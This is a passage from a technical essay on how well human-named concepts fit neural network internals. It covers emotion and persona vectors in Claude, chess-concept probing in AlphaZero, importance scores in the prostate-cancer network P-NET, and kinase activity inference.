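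Joint regression can't reliably separate the contributions of vectors this similar. With a cosine of 0.974, the formula for two overlapping vectors divides by $1-0.974^2 \approx 0.05$, so an error of 0.01 in the projection score for "afraid" would change its coefficient by about 0.2. Merging near-synonyms would make the scores easier to read, but would lose any real difference between the words.

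A state with no name in the list could in principle appear as a mixture of named ones. Two later experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues show how far this happens. In the first, they had Claude write dialogues in which each speaker had a separately assigned emotion. The model represented the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's along nearly unrelated directions. The original story vectors are closer to the current speaker's vectors.

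The vector for the other speaker's anger is closest to the current-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.33. Someone scoring activations with only the current-speaker vectors might therefore mistake a representation of the other speaker's anger for one of guilt. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the vector partly encodes how one would react to an angry person. Consistent with this, steering with the vector made Claude apologise. But the overlap with "sorry" accounts for only 13% of the vector's squared length.

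The second experiment used dialogues in which a speaker has one emotion and displays another, such as a man who is desperate after missing a promotion but discusses it calmly. The resulting vectors, which Sofroniew and colleagues call emotion deflection vectors, seem to represent denial of the hidden emotion rather than the emotion itself. They score high on statements such as "I am not angry", and steering with them makes characters deny their feelings. The one for anger has little overlap with the story vector for "angry" and is more similar to those for "docile" and "hurt".

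They then removed what the story vectors could account for by taking out the directions that hold 99% of the variance among them. About 80% of each deflection vector's length, or 64% of its squared length, remained as residual. The 171 words can therefore represent only about a third of such a vector's squared length, as a mixture that gives little hint of denial. The original scores didn't reveal this gap, and the researchers found the deflection vectors only because they had written dialogues about concealed emotion. The deflection vectors also score high on some very positive prompts, so they aren't fully understood.

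Sofroniew and colleagues expect language models to represent other human states too, such as hunger and physical discomfort, and say the same method could extract many of them. They chose emotions because assistants express them often. They also say they can't rule out that their method missed representations specific to the assistant.

The list of emotion words could be checked against features found without labels. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to extract emotion features from language models and also found them arranged by valence and arousal. This supports the broad layout, but not the choice of words. A direct test would be to train a sparse autoencoder on Claude's activations, select the features that affect emotional text, and measure how much of each feature the 171 vectors can account for. Sofroniew and colleagues report no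 such comparison.

### Traits and roles

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used much the same method but concentrated on three character traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. Each vector is the mean activation over answers that show the trait minus the mean over answers that don't, so adding a fourth trait would leave the first three vectors unchanged.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had language models play 275 roles and computed a vector for each role from the answers. They subtracted the average of these vectors from the average for the models' usual assistant character. The difference is a direction that measures how far a model has moved from that character towards other roles. It depends on the whole list of roles, just as the emotion vectors depend on the whole list of emotion words. Replacing fantastical roles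 such as ghosts with more professions would change the average, and so change what counts as moving away from the assistant.

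## AlphaZero: human chess concepts in a system that plays better than humans

Claude learned from human writing, so one would expect human emotion words to fit its activations to some degree. AlphaZero is a harder test of whether human concepts fit a network's activations, because it learned without seeing any human games. DeepMind's program learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself and became better than any person at all three. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in its activations. Schut and colleagues later searched it for concepts that human players lack.

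AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value, which is a prediction of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network. Each of its 20 main layers computes 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board.

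### Functions instead of examples

As in Othello, short functions can define many chess concepts. The simplest return yes or no, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. Others return a number, such as how many squares a side's pieces attack. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 functions and took another 93 from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function. They chose this version because AlphaZero had played against it, in games that the book *Game Changer* studies.

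Some functions include their programmers' judgement. Stockfish's "threats" score, for example, combines several kinds of threat, each with a weight that the programmers chose.

The list is also uneven. The 93 Stockfish functions are variants of only 13 basic terms, computed separately for each side and phase of the game. About 35 of the other 116 functions concern pawn structure, while those for possible captures cover only eight of the 64 squares. No function measures long-term compensation for a sacrificed piece, a familiar idea to strong players. McGrath and colleagues' longer preprint (2021) calls the list a starting point that falls far short of what people know about chess.

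### When and where a concept becomes readable

McGrath and colleagues took their positions from 100,000 human games. For each numerical function $c$, they trained a linear probe on 100,000 positions by minimising

$$\frac1N\sum_n\big(w^\top h(x_n)+b-c(x_n)\big)^2+\lambda\big(\lVert w\rVert_1+|b|\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second pushes most weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small fraction of the 16,384 units. This makes it less likely that the probe itself computes the concept instead of reading it from the network.

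They then measured the fit on 30,000 other positions. If $g(x)$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ the average value of the function, the score is

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m\big(c(x_m)-g(x_m)\big)^2}{\sum_m\big(c(x_m)-\bar c\big)^2}.$$

A perfect probe has an $r^2$ of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an $r^2$ of 0. At 0.75, the typical error is half the function's standard deviation. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

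They repeated this for every layer and for many saved versions of the network from a million-step training run. A "what-when-where plot" shows the results for one concept, with training time along one axis and depth along the other. The plot includes the raw input and the untrained network, so it shows whether training made the concept easier to read.

Most concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 training steps. After that, the score rose quickly over the early layers and usually levelled off by about layer 10. A second training run gave similar plots. Results varied widely between concepts.

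| Concept | What the function measures | How readable it was |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position | $r^2$ above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 steps on |
| Queen capture | Whether a side can take the opponent's queen | High, after rising over the early layers |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn | High, and rising throughout the network |
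| Threats | Stockfish's weighted score for all threats | Relatively low, with a peak in an early layer |
| Imbalance | Stockfish's comparison of the two sides' combinations of pieces | Readable in early layers but not in the last |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | How many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as a side's only bishop | Low even at its peak |

A few concepts scored near zero everywhere. Others, such as the number of pieces a player has, were easy to read even from the input, so a high score for them is not evidence of what the network learned.

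### What a poor fit can mean

A low score doesn't show that the network lacks the concept, because the penalty on the weights can hide information spread over many units. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical channel that is active at the square of the opponent's queen when the queen can be captured. The channel fully represents the concept, but reading it requires a weight for every square.

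In a simplified calculation, the probe would miss capturable queens on squares where they are rare. Suppose the channel's activation is 1 on the queen's square when a capture is possible and 0 everywhere else, and that the probe has no constant term. If a capture is possible on a given square in a share $p$ of positions, the best weight for that square is $1-\lambda/(2p)$, or zero if this is negative. With $\lambda=0.01$, the weight is 0.9 for a square with $p=5\%$, 0.5 for one with $p=1\%$, and zero for one with $p=0.5\%$ or less. McGrath and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the low scores of many pawn concepts, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

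AlphaZero may also recognise the parts of a concept but weigh them differently from Stockfish's programmers. For example, specific threats, such as capturing the queen, were easy to read from its activations, but Stockfish's combined threat score was not.

A score may also fall in later layers because the network has used the information and discarded it, or has encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a larger decline in a different chess network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, though a non-linear encoding of familiar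 concepts could also lower the probes' accuracy.

Large prediction errors can also reveal a limitation in the function. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions (about 15) where the probe's predictions of Stockfish's total score had the largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Even if White could do this in a fifth of all positions, finding it in 12 out of 12 by chance would be extremely unlikely.

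The researchers think this is because the two programs search differently. Stockfish extends its search during an exchange of pieces, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so the network itself has to look ahead. Mate threats are easy to read from the network, which also suggests that it looks ahead.

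Later work tested look-ahead more directly in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Jenner and colleagues (2024) showed that Leela's network learns to look ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) investigates this further by replacing the network's activations with those from an altered position.

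### From concepts to evaluations

A probe can detect information that the network may not use, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value for a position from the concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the weights converged by 128,000 training steps to roughly the values beginners learn, such as 9 pawns for a queen.

Among six of Stockfish's broader terms, material (the total value of the pieces) became important first. King safety, threats and mobility became substantially more important from about 32,000 training steps. Imbalance ended with a weight near zero, which fits its absence from the last layer.

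Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, assessed games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. His account matches the order in which the concepts became important for predicting AlphaZero's value estimate.

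This is still correlational evidence, and intervening on a chess concept is difficult. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check. Editing the activations instead might produce a state that never occurs in play.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* uses the Stockfish functions in a way that brings them closer to the network's behaviour. It obtains a probability for each move from every layer, then calculates how much those moves would change each concept on average. If layer $l$ gives move $m$ the probability $p_l(m)$, and $x_m$ is the position after that move, the result is

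$$\sum_m p_l(m)\big[c(x_m)-c(x)\big].$$

A positive value for king safety means that the layer favours moves that make the king safer. It doesn't show that king safety is why the layer favours them, because the same moves may score better on several concepts at once.

### Factors without names

McGrath and colleagues recognised that probing could miss concepts that weren't on their list, so they also decomposed the activations without labels. For each layer, they approximated the 256 numbers on each square as a weighted sum of 36 learned factors, with no negative weights. This gave 720 factors across the 20 layers.

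They describe four of these factors as examples. Two show diagonal moves available to the player and to the opponent, a third counts how many of the opponent's pieces can reach each square, and the fourth seems to mark good moves for the player. They don't count how many of the 720 factors they could name, but they say most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

The scores of most named concepts level off or fall after the early layers, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that their list describes only the earlier part of the network. The later layers may be choosing moves or computing features that the list doesn't include.

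They also calculated which piece positions correlate with a single unit's activation. One first-layer unit responds to a pattern around the central square e4, but its activation also correlates with rooks in the far corners. The layer's filters are too small to cover both areas. The correlation arises because the central pattern occurs mainly in openings, when the rooks usually haven't moved. A name based on these correlations alone would therefore include pieces that the unit doesn't detect.

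### Searching beyond human games

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that are absent from human play. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They then used AlphaZero's search to generate the continuation it ranked highest and some worse ones.

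Let $h_t^+$ and $h_t^-$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation and of a worse one. The concept vector is the solution to

$$\min_v\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top h_t^+\ge v^\top h_t^-\ \text{for every }t.$$

The projection onto $v$ must therefore be at least as high throughout the preferred line. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. A vector of zeros would satisfy these conditions as written, so a useful solution also needs a minimum difference between the two sides.

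Suppose this minimum is 1, and the differences $h_t^+-h_t^-$ after two moves are $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,-1,1)$. The solution is $v=(0.5,0,0)$, because only the first unit is consistently more active in the preferred line. A real layer has thousands of units, and when there are far fewer conditions than units, some vector will almost always satisfy them. Finding a vector is therefore weak evidence of a concept, so the method depends on the next step.

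The researchers checked the method on concepts with known labels and report that it found high-quality vectors from little data. But those concepts can be shown in a single position, whereas the new ones involve sequences of moves.

Schut and colleagues first filtered the vectors by whether another network could learn from them. For each vector, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the same conditions. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained this student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on these positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

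The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than the same number of directions from the grandmaster games, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original vectors.

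Passing the second filter doesn't prove that a concept is new to people. A grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games. The concept vectors also come from AlphaZero's games, so they may be easier to reproduce from AlphaZero's directions even when the idea is familiar.

### Four grandmasters

To test whether people could learn the concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. After attempting these, the players studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles the players attempted before and after studying the solutions, and never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

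| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain highly significant but seems too small. By the usual formula, 13 changes with these counts and this average have a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the p-value at about 0.02 at best. A test that only compares the number of gains with the number of losses gives 0.11. Both calculations treat the concepts as independent, although the scores came from only four people.

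The article describes no control group, so it's unclear why the players improved. They may have learned the concepts, or simply learned to expect unusual moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They also call the study a proof of concept because it was small. Their experiment with the student network included a comparison with random positions. An equivalent test for people would have some grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test.

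One concept shows how hard it is to say what the players learned. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This made it possible to sacrifice the queen (9 points by the usual values) for a bishop and a knight (6 points), which was worthwhile because of the weakness around the king. The player who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2, and called an idea from another of its puzzles "not natural".

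Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They describe it roughly as exploiting tactical weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They also built a graph linking the new concept vectors to those for named concepts. In the graph, this vector is linked to "space", a Stockfish score for safe squares near the centre, and to "recapture". These links give some idea of what the vector represents, but only in terms of concepts that people already had.

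Lomasov and colleagues point out that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess positions. The transformer they examined plays at about 2750 Elo in standard chess but much closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Testing AlphaZero's concepts on Chess960 positions could show whether they are general or depend on familiar arrangements of pieces.

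## P-NET: how well-connected genes and pathways gain importance from the wiring

McGrath and colleagues had to search AlphaZero's activations for each chess concept on their list, but in a pathway-shaped network, every hidden unit has a name before training begins. The designers assign each unit to a gene or a biological pathway, a group of genes whose products work together on a task such as repairing DNA. They connect two units only if a database records a link between the genes or pathways those units represent.

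Unlike a concept bottleneck model, a pathway-shaped network has no labels to train its named units on, because nobody has recorded how active each pathway is in each patient. A unit is called "DNA repair" only because it receives input from the genes that the database lists under DNA repair.

After training, researchers score each unit by how much it contributes to the prediction, and take a high score as a sign that the gene or pathway matters in the disease. But the score also depends on how the unit is connected, and databases record more links for genes that people have studied more, so study bias becomes part of the network's architecture. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers on such networks and found no standard benchmarks for them. Researchers haven't settled on a name either, and call them "visible", "knowledge-primed"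 or "biologically informed" networks.

### How P-NET scores genes and pathways

Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues built P-NET, one of the best-known examples, to tell primary prostate tumours from metastatic ones that no longer respond to hormone treatment (*Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, 2021). They had data from 1,013 patients, 333 of whom had metastatic cancer.

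Each gene's unit receives three inputs: whether the gene is mutated, whether the tumour has extra copies of it, and whether the tumour has lost copies of it. The gene units feed into units for narrow pathways, which feed into units for broader ones. The links come from Reactome, a curated database of pathways. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023), a later test of P-NET, reports 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways in six layers. The original paper reports 3,007 pathways.

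If $x$ holds the outputs of one layer, the next layer computes

$$y = \tanh\big((M\circ W)^\top x + b\big).$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $M$ is a fixed matrix with a 1 wherever Reactome records a link and a 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying each weight by the matching entry of $M$, so a missing link has a weight of zero throughout training. This leaves about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million if every unit were connected to all units in the next layer.

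P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93. On two further groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of the primary tumours and 80% of the metastatic ones.

To measure importance, Elmarakeby and colleagues used DeepLIFT. This method compares the network's output $t$ for a patient with its output $t_0$ for a reference input, and divides the difference among the units of a layer, so that the shares $C_i$ satisfy

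$$\sum_i C_i = t - t_0.$$

A unit's importance score is the absolute value of the sum of its shares over all test patients. Elmarakeby and colleagues expected units with very many connections to score too highly, so they divided a unit's score by its number of connections if that number was more than five standard deviations above the mean.

The highest-ranked genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known to drive prostate cancer, and some less expected ones such as MDM4. Disabling MDM4 reduced the viability of four prostate cancer cell lines by about 50 to 80%. The experiment is good evidence that MDM4 matters in these cells, but it doesn't test the scores P-NET gave to thousands of other genes and pathways.

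### Retraining with new random seeds

Training starts from random weights, which depend on an arbitrary number called the seed. Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data with different seeds. The new networks predicted about as well as the original, so there was no reason to prefer the original's importance scores. Many units had similar scores each time, but a significant number scored differently in the original than in the retrained networks. In each of the last two layers, the unit that ranked first in the original ranked second in the retrained networks.

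A second model, DTox, which predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. Correlations between the importance scores of pairs of retrained networks ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. Esser-Skala and Fortelny looked at 25 pathway-shaped models and found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly.

*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) had already used a simulated network to show how such instability can arise. Two hidden units received equally useful information, and the network could rely on either. Across training runs, a high weight on one therefore tended to come with a low weight on the other (correlation −0.79). Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, forced the network to use both and raised the correlation to 0.99.

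Fortelny and Bock also trained a network on real data from T cells, a type of immune cell. Its inputs were gene activity levels, its hidden units represented regulatory proteins, and it predicted whether the receptor on the cell's surface had received a stimulus. Switching off 10% of units at a time raised the median correlation between runs from 0.74 to 0.91 and lowered the median AUC only slightly, from 0.984 to 0.982.

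Dropout and averaging over many runs reduce the influence of the random seed, but neither removes errors that recur in every run, such as those caused by the wiring.

### Control inputs and shuffled labels

Fortelny and Bock measured the effect of the wiring by training networks on artificial data in which every input predicts the answer equally well. Any consistent difference in importance must then come from the network's structure. In one of these simulations, unit A was connected to two units in the layer below and unit B to eight, and B received the higher weight.

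Esser-Skala and Fortelny prepared control inputs of this kind for P-NET. They gave all genes a mutation and extra copies in every metastatic sample, and made all genes normal in every primary sample. The network's AUC was close to 1, as expected when any single gene is enough to distinguish the two sample types. Some units still received much higher importance scores than others, and the pattern was similar across all the retrained networks.

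The units that ranked highest on real data scored far higher with it than with control inputs, so the wiring alone couldn't explain their high scores. But many lower-ranked units scored no higher with real data than with control inputs.

Control inputs make the task very easy. To test the opposite case, Esser-Skala and Fortelny kept the patients' real genetic data but randomly shuffled the labels "primary" and "metastatic". The network could learn only chance patterns, and its AUC on new patients fell to about 0.5. The importance scores were again reproducible, and they were similar in size to the scores from real labels. Their correlation with the real-label scores was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the scores from control inputs. Some top-ranked units scored highly even with shuffled labels.

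The two controls measure slightly different things. Shuffling the labels leaves the inputs unchanged, so some genes are still mutated in many patients and others in very few. A network trained on shuffled labels can make more use of a gene that varies between patients. Its scores may therefore reflect how often a gene is altered as well as how it is connected, which could be one reason they resemble the real scores more closely than the other control's scores do.

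### Why counting connections isn't enough

Esser-Skala and Fortelny then compared importance with several measures of a unit's position, including reachability and betweenness. Reachability is the number of units whose output can reach a given unit, directly or through others. Betweenness depends on how many of the shortest paths between other units pass through it. Both correlated strongly with importance, whether the labels were real or shuffled. Shuffled labels have no relation to the disease, so the correlation found with them can't be explained by central pathways mattering more in cancer.

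The number of direct connections correlated less strongly with importance. This helps explain why P-NET's correction, which uses only that number, falls short. A broad pathway might receive input directly from only two narrower pathways but, through them, from a thousand genes.

The correction also affects very few units, because at most one unit in 26 can be more than five standard deviations above the mean, whatever the distribution of connections. It also makes scores drop suddenly at the cut-off. If the mean is 4 connections and the standard deviation is 8, the cut-off is 44. A unit with 44 connections and a score of 4.5 keeps its score, but the score of a unit with 45 connections falls from 4.5 to 0.1.

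Every gene unit has the same three inputs, so reachability can't explain why genes score unequally with shuffled labels. The differences are more likely to come from the pathways the genes feed into and from how often each gene is altered.

DeepLIFT may be working correctly in all these cases. A well-connected unit can have a large influence on the network's output, and an accurate measure will then give it a high score. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim, 2026) likewise argues that explanations of models built on biological networks can be faithful to the model and still favour highly connected or heavily studied genes. It is a mistake to treat a unit's influence within the network as evidence about the disease.

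### Subtracting the control score

This example shows how a control can correct the scores. Suppose pathway A has two genes and pathway B has eight, and a pathway's score is the number of its genes that help the prediction. In the real data, both of A's genes and three of B's help, so B ranks higher, by 3 to 2. On control inputs, every gene helps, so A scores 2 and B scores 8. Subtracting the control scores from the real ones gives 0 for A and −5 for B, which puts A first.

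Real and control scores must be on the same scale before one is subtracted from the other. Esser-Skala and Fortelny used quantile normalisation, which gives both sets of scores the same distribution while preserving the order within each. They averaged each unit's scores over the retrained networks and subtracted the average for shuffled labels from the average for real ones. A positive difference means the unit is more important than expected from the control.

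In the gene layer, AR had a strongly positive corrected score. AR is the gene for the androgen receptor, through which male hormones act on prostate cells, and many earlier studies had linked it to prostate cancer. MDM4's score also remained positive, which agrees with the laboratory experiments. TP53's score became negative. The gene has roles in many processes, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that its high original score was due to the network's biases.

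TP53 may still be important in prostate cancer despite its negative score. Quantile normalisation makes the corrected scores add up to zero, so some must be negative for others to be positive. A gene that ranks first in every control network can't score above zero, however important it is, because no real score can exceed that gene's control score.

Fortelny and Bock found a similar problem in their T cell network. Two proteins at the top of the network, including the receptor, had the highest possible weights on both real and control data. The comparison therefore couldn't identify either protein as important, even though the experimenters had stimulated the receptor.

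Esser-Skala and Fortelny also tested the correction on a separate collection of lung, breast, colorectal and prostate tumours. For each cancer, they trained P-NET to predict metastasis and then compared the importance scores between cancers. The uncorrected scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that much of the ranking had little to do with the particular cancer. After correction, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47.

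This is expected if the wiring had dominated. If a shared wiring effect made up three quarters of the variance in every cancer's scores, and the remaining quarter was unrelated between cancers, the correlation would be 0.75. Subtracting the wiring effect exactly would reduce it to zero. But a low correlation alone doesn't show that the corrected scores are right, since random noise would also be uncorrelated between cancers. Some genes also matter in several cancers, and a good correction should preserve that similarity. The results for AR and MDM4 are therefore a useful second check, though they cover only two genes.

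Agreement with known biology can be misleading without a control. When Fortelny and Bock randomly rearranged the links in their T cell network, the uncorrected weights still identified known T cell regulators about as well as those of the original network. This happened even when they trained the rearranged networks on control inputs, which contain no information about T cells. The rearrangement had left enough of the original structure in place to produce this result. The original network ranked among the best only after they corrected the weights.

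### What the database leaves out

Subtraction can correct a unit's score, but a pathway missing from the database has no unit. Its genes may still influence the prediction through other pathways. Suppose a missing pathway consists of four genes whose mutations predict metastasis, and three of them also belong to a listed pathway unrelated to metastasis. The listed pathway will gain importance from those three genes. This gain disappears when the labels are shuffled, so subtraction doesn't remove it, and the unrelated pathway's corrected score is positive. The same error occurred in the arithmetic of missing names, where an unnamed feature's effect was attributed to a named one.

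Genes can be missing too. The mutation data that Esser-Skala and Fortelny used cover 14,378 genes, but P-NET has units for only 9,229. At least 5,149 of the genes, or 36%, therefore can't affect its predictions.

A network can also predict well when its pathway names are wrong. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) compared 15 published pathway-based models with versions that had the same number of links between genes and pathways, but placed at random. None of the original models did significantly better than its random version, and three did significantly worse. Caranzano and colleagues conclude that the models benefit from having few connections rather than from having the right ones. Similarly, Yan and colleagues found that random phrases can work as well as meaningful attributes when the list of concepts is long.

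The random versions also ranked individual genes similarly. In one model, 21 of the 100 most important features were known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 in its random counterpart. In two other models, the rankings from the real and random versions had correlations of 0.40 and 0.56. A network can thus identify relevant genes without correct pathways. But the pathway units of a random network have no biological meaning, so its accuracy and gene ranking cannot support an interpretation of those units.

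Fortelny and Bock, by contrast, found that rearranging the links in their T cell network generally made its predictions worse. Correct links may therefore help on some tasks, but the benefit has to be shown for each model. Elmarakeby and colleagues found that P-NET outperformed a fully connected network with the same number of weights, most clearly when they trained on 500 patients or fewer. A randomly wired P-NET would be a better comparison, because it would separate the effect of the biology from the effect of having few connections per unit.

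Databases also contain false links, and training may deal with some of these. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, tested this with LEMBAS, a network that simulates how signals travel through a cell to the proteins that switch genes on and off. They added 100 random false links to each network and trained it with a penalty on large weights. They then compared the sizes of the false and original weights using a measure that amounts to

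$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{\text{average size of the added weights}}{\text{average size of the original weights}}.$$

A ratio of 0 means that training removed the false links completely, and 1 means that it treated them like the others. Nordenstorm and colleagues trained 50 networks for each combination of three datasets (one simulated and two from immune cells) and three penalty strengths. The ratio was below 1 in seven of the nine combinations. The exceptions were the two weaker penalties on the larger immune-cell dataset, one of which gave the best predictions for that dataset. Choosing the penalty by predictive accuracy alone could therefore leave the false links in place.

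Nordenstorm and colleagues argue that designers can include uncertain links because training will weaken the wrong ones, though they acknowledge that training can't add missing ones. Their test also doesn't address the bias that Esser-Skala and Fortelny found. A well-studied gene may have many recorded links, all correct, while a little-studied gene has just as many in reality but few on record, so removing false links wouldn't make the two comparable.

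Nordenstorm and colleagues also found that links with more supporting references in the literature tended to have larger weights, which they take as a sign that the weights reflect real mechanisms. But well-studied links may also occupy more central positions in the network, which could increase their weights regardless of the mechanism.

### Kinases: scores that experiments can check

Nobody knows the correct importance score for most of P-NET's units. In the related problem of estimating how active kinases are, the correct answer is known for some kinases. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to specific sites on proteins, which changes how those proteins behave. Humans have roughly 540 kinases and more than 350,000 such sites. Instruments can measure phosphate levels at thousands of sites at once, and researchers estimate a kinase's activity from the levels at its known target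 sites.

This has the same structure as scoring a network's activations with a knowledge set. The measured levels take the place of the activation, the kinases are the named features, and the lists of known targets define those features. The advantage is that researchers can block a kinase with a drug and check whether its score changes more than the others.

One common score compares a kinase's targets with all measured sites:

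$$z = \frac{(\bar x_{\text{targets}} - \bar x_{\text{all}})\sqrt m}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average change in phosphate level, $m$ is the number of known targets measured, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over all sites. Suppose the targets' average change is half a standard deviation above the overall average. With 5 known targets, $z$ is 1.1, and with 100 it is 5. The larger score is justified as a measure of confidence, since an average over 100 sites is less likely to be that high by chance. But ranking kinases by $z$ would put the well-studied one far ahead, even if both had changed equally.

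Müller-Dott, Jaehnig and colleagues (2025) compared 19 scoring methods in *Comprehensive evaluation of phosphoproteomic-based kinase activity inference*. They collected 230 experiments in which researchers had changed the activity of known kinases, about 80 in total. When they took the kinases' targets from PhosphoSitePlus, a widely used curated database, 135 of these experiments had measurements for at least five targets of the kinase that had been changed.

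The z-score did best overall. It ranked the affected kinase at 0.24 on average, where 0 is the top of the ranking and 1 the bottom, and its AUC was 0.79. The affected kinase was among the top 20 in 89% of cases, but among the top 5 in only 27%. More complicated methods generally did no better than simple ones such as the z-score or the average of the targets. These tests rely on the assumption that the kinase a drug is meant to affect changes the most, although drugs often affect other kinases too.

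Müller-Dott and colleagues checked in several ways whether well-studied kinases had an unfair advantage. They used the number of measured targets as an activity score, and it did worse than nearly all the real methods. They also ranked the tested kinases in experiments that hadn't targeted them. With the z-score, the average rank was 0.53, close to the middle, so these kinases didn't score highly all the time.

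The best-studied kinases, those with the most measured targets, had no consistent advantage. In the drug experiments, kinases with 11 to 25 targets did better than those with either 5 to 10 or more than 25. The comparison didn't include kinases with fewer than five targets, so it doesn't show how well the scores work for the least-studied ones.

To include more kinases, Müller-Dott and colleagues added a test based on tumours. For each kinase, they selected the tumours with the highest and lowest levels of the kinase protein and checked whether the activity score could tell the two groups apart. This test covered up to 388 kinases, but the correct answers are less certain because a cell can contain a lot of an inactive kinase. A version based on phosphate sites known to activate the kinases covered fewer kinases and gave similar results. In the protein-level test, the scores separated the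 two groups best for kinases with more than 25 targets, with an average AUC of 0.82.

The choice of target list mattered more than the choice among the better scoring methods. With the z-score, a combination of three curated lists had an average AUC of 0.73 over the three tests. OmniPath, a broader collection, had 0.71, and a list of targets from test-tube experiments had 0.59. But these averages cover different kinases, because each list has enough targets for a different set. On the kinases that all the lists could score, OmniPath reached 0.76 and NetworKIN, a list of computer-predicted targets, reached 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the curated combination. Adding NetworKIN's predictions to the curated lists also improved the results on tumours, though not in the drug experiments. Curated lists are a sound default, but the evidence doesn't show that they are always best.

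According to Lussana, Müller-Dott and colleagues (2024), in *PhosX*, 150 human kinases have no known target, so methods that rely on lists of known targets can't score them. PhosX tries to fill this gap using laboratory measurements of which protein sequences each kinase prefers. It assigns every measured site to the ten kinases whose preferences fit it best, then tests whether a kinase's assigned sites tend to increase or decrease together. It can therefore score kinases whose sequence preferences are known, even if their targets aren't.

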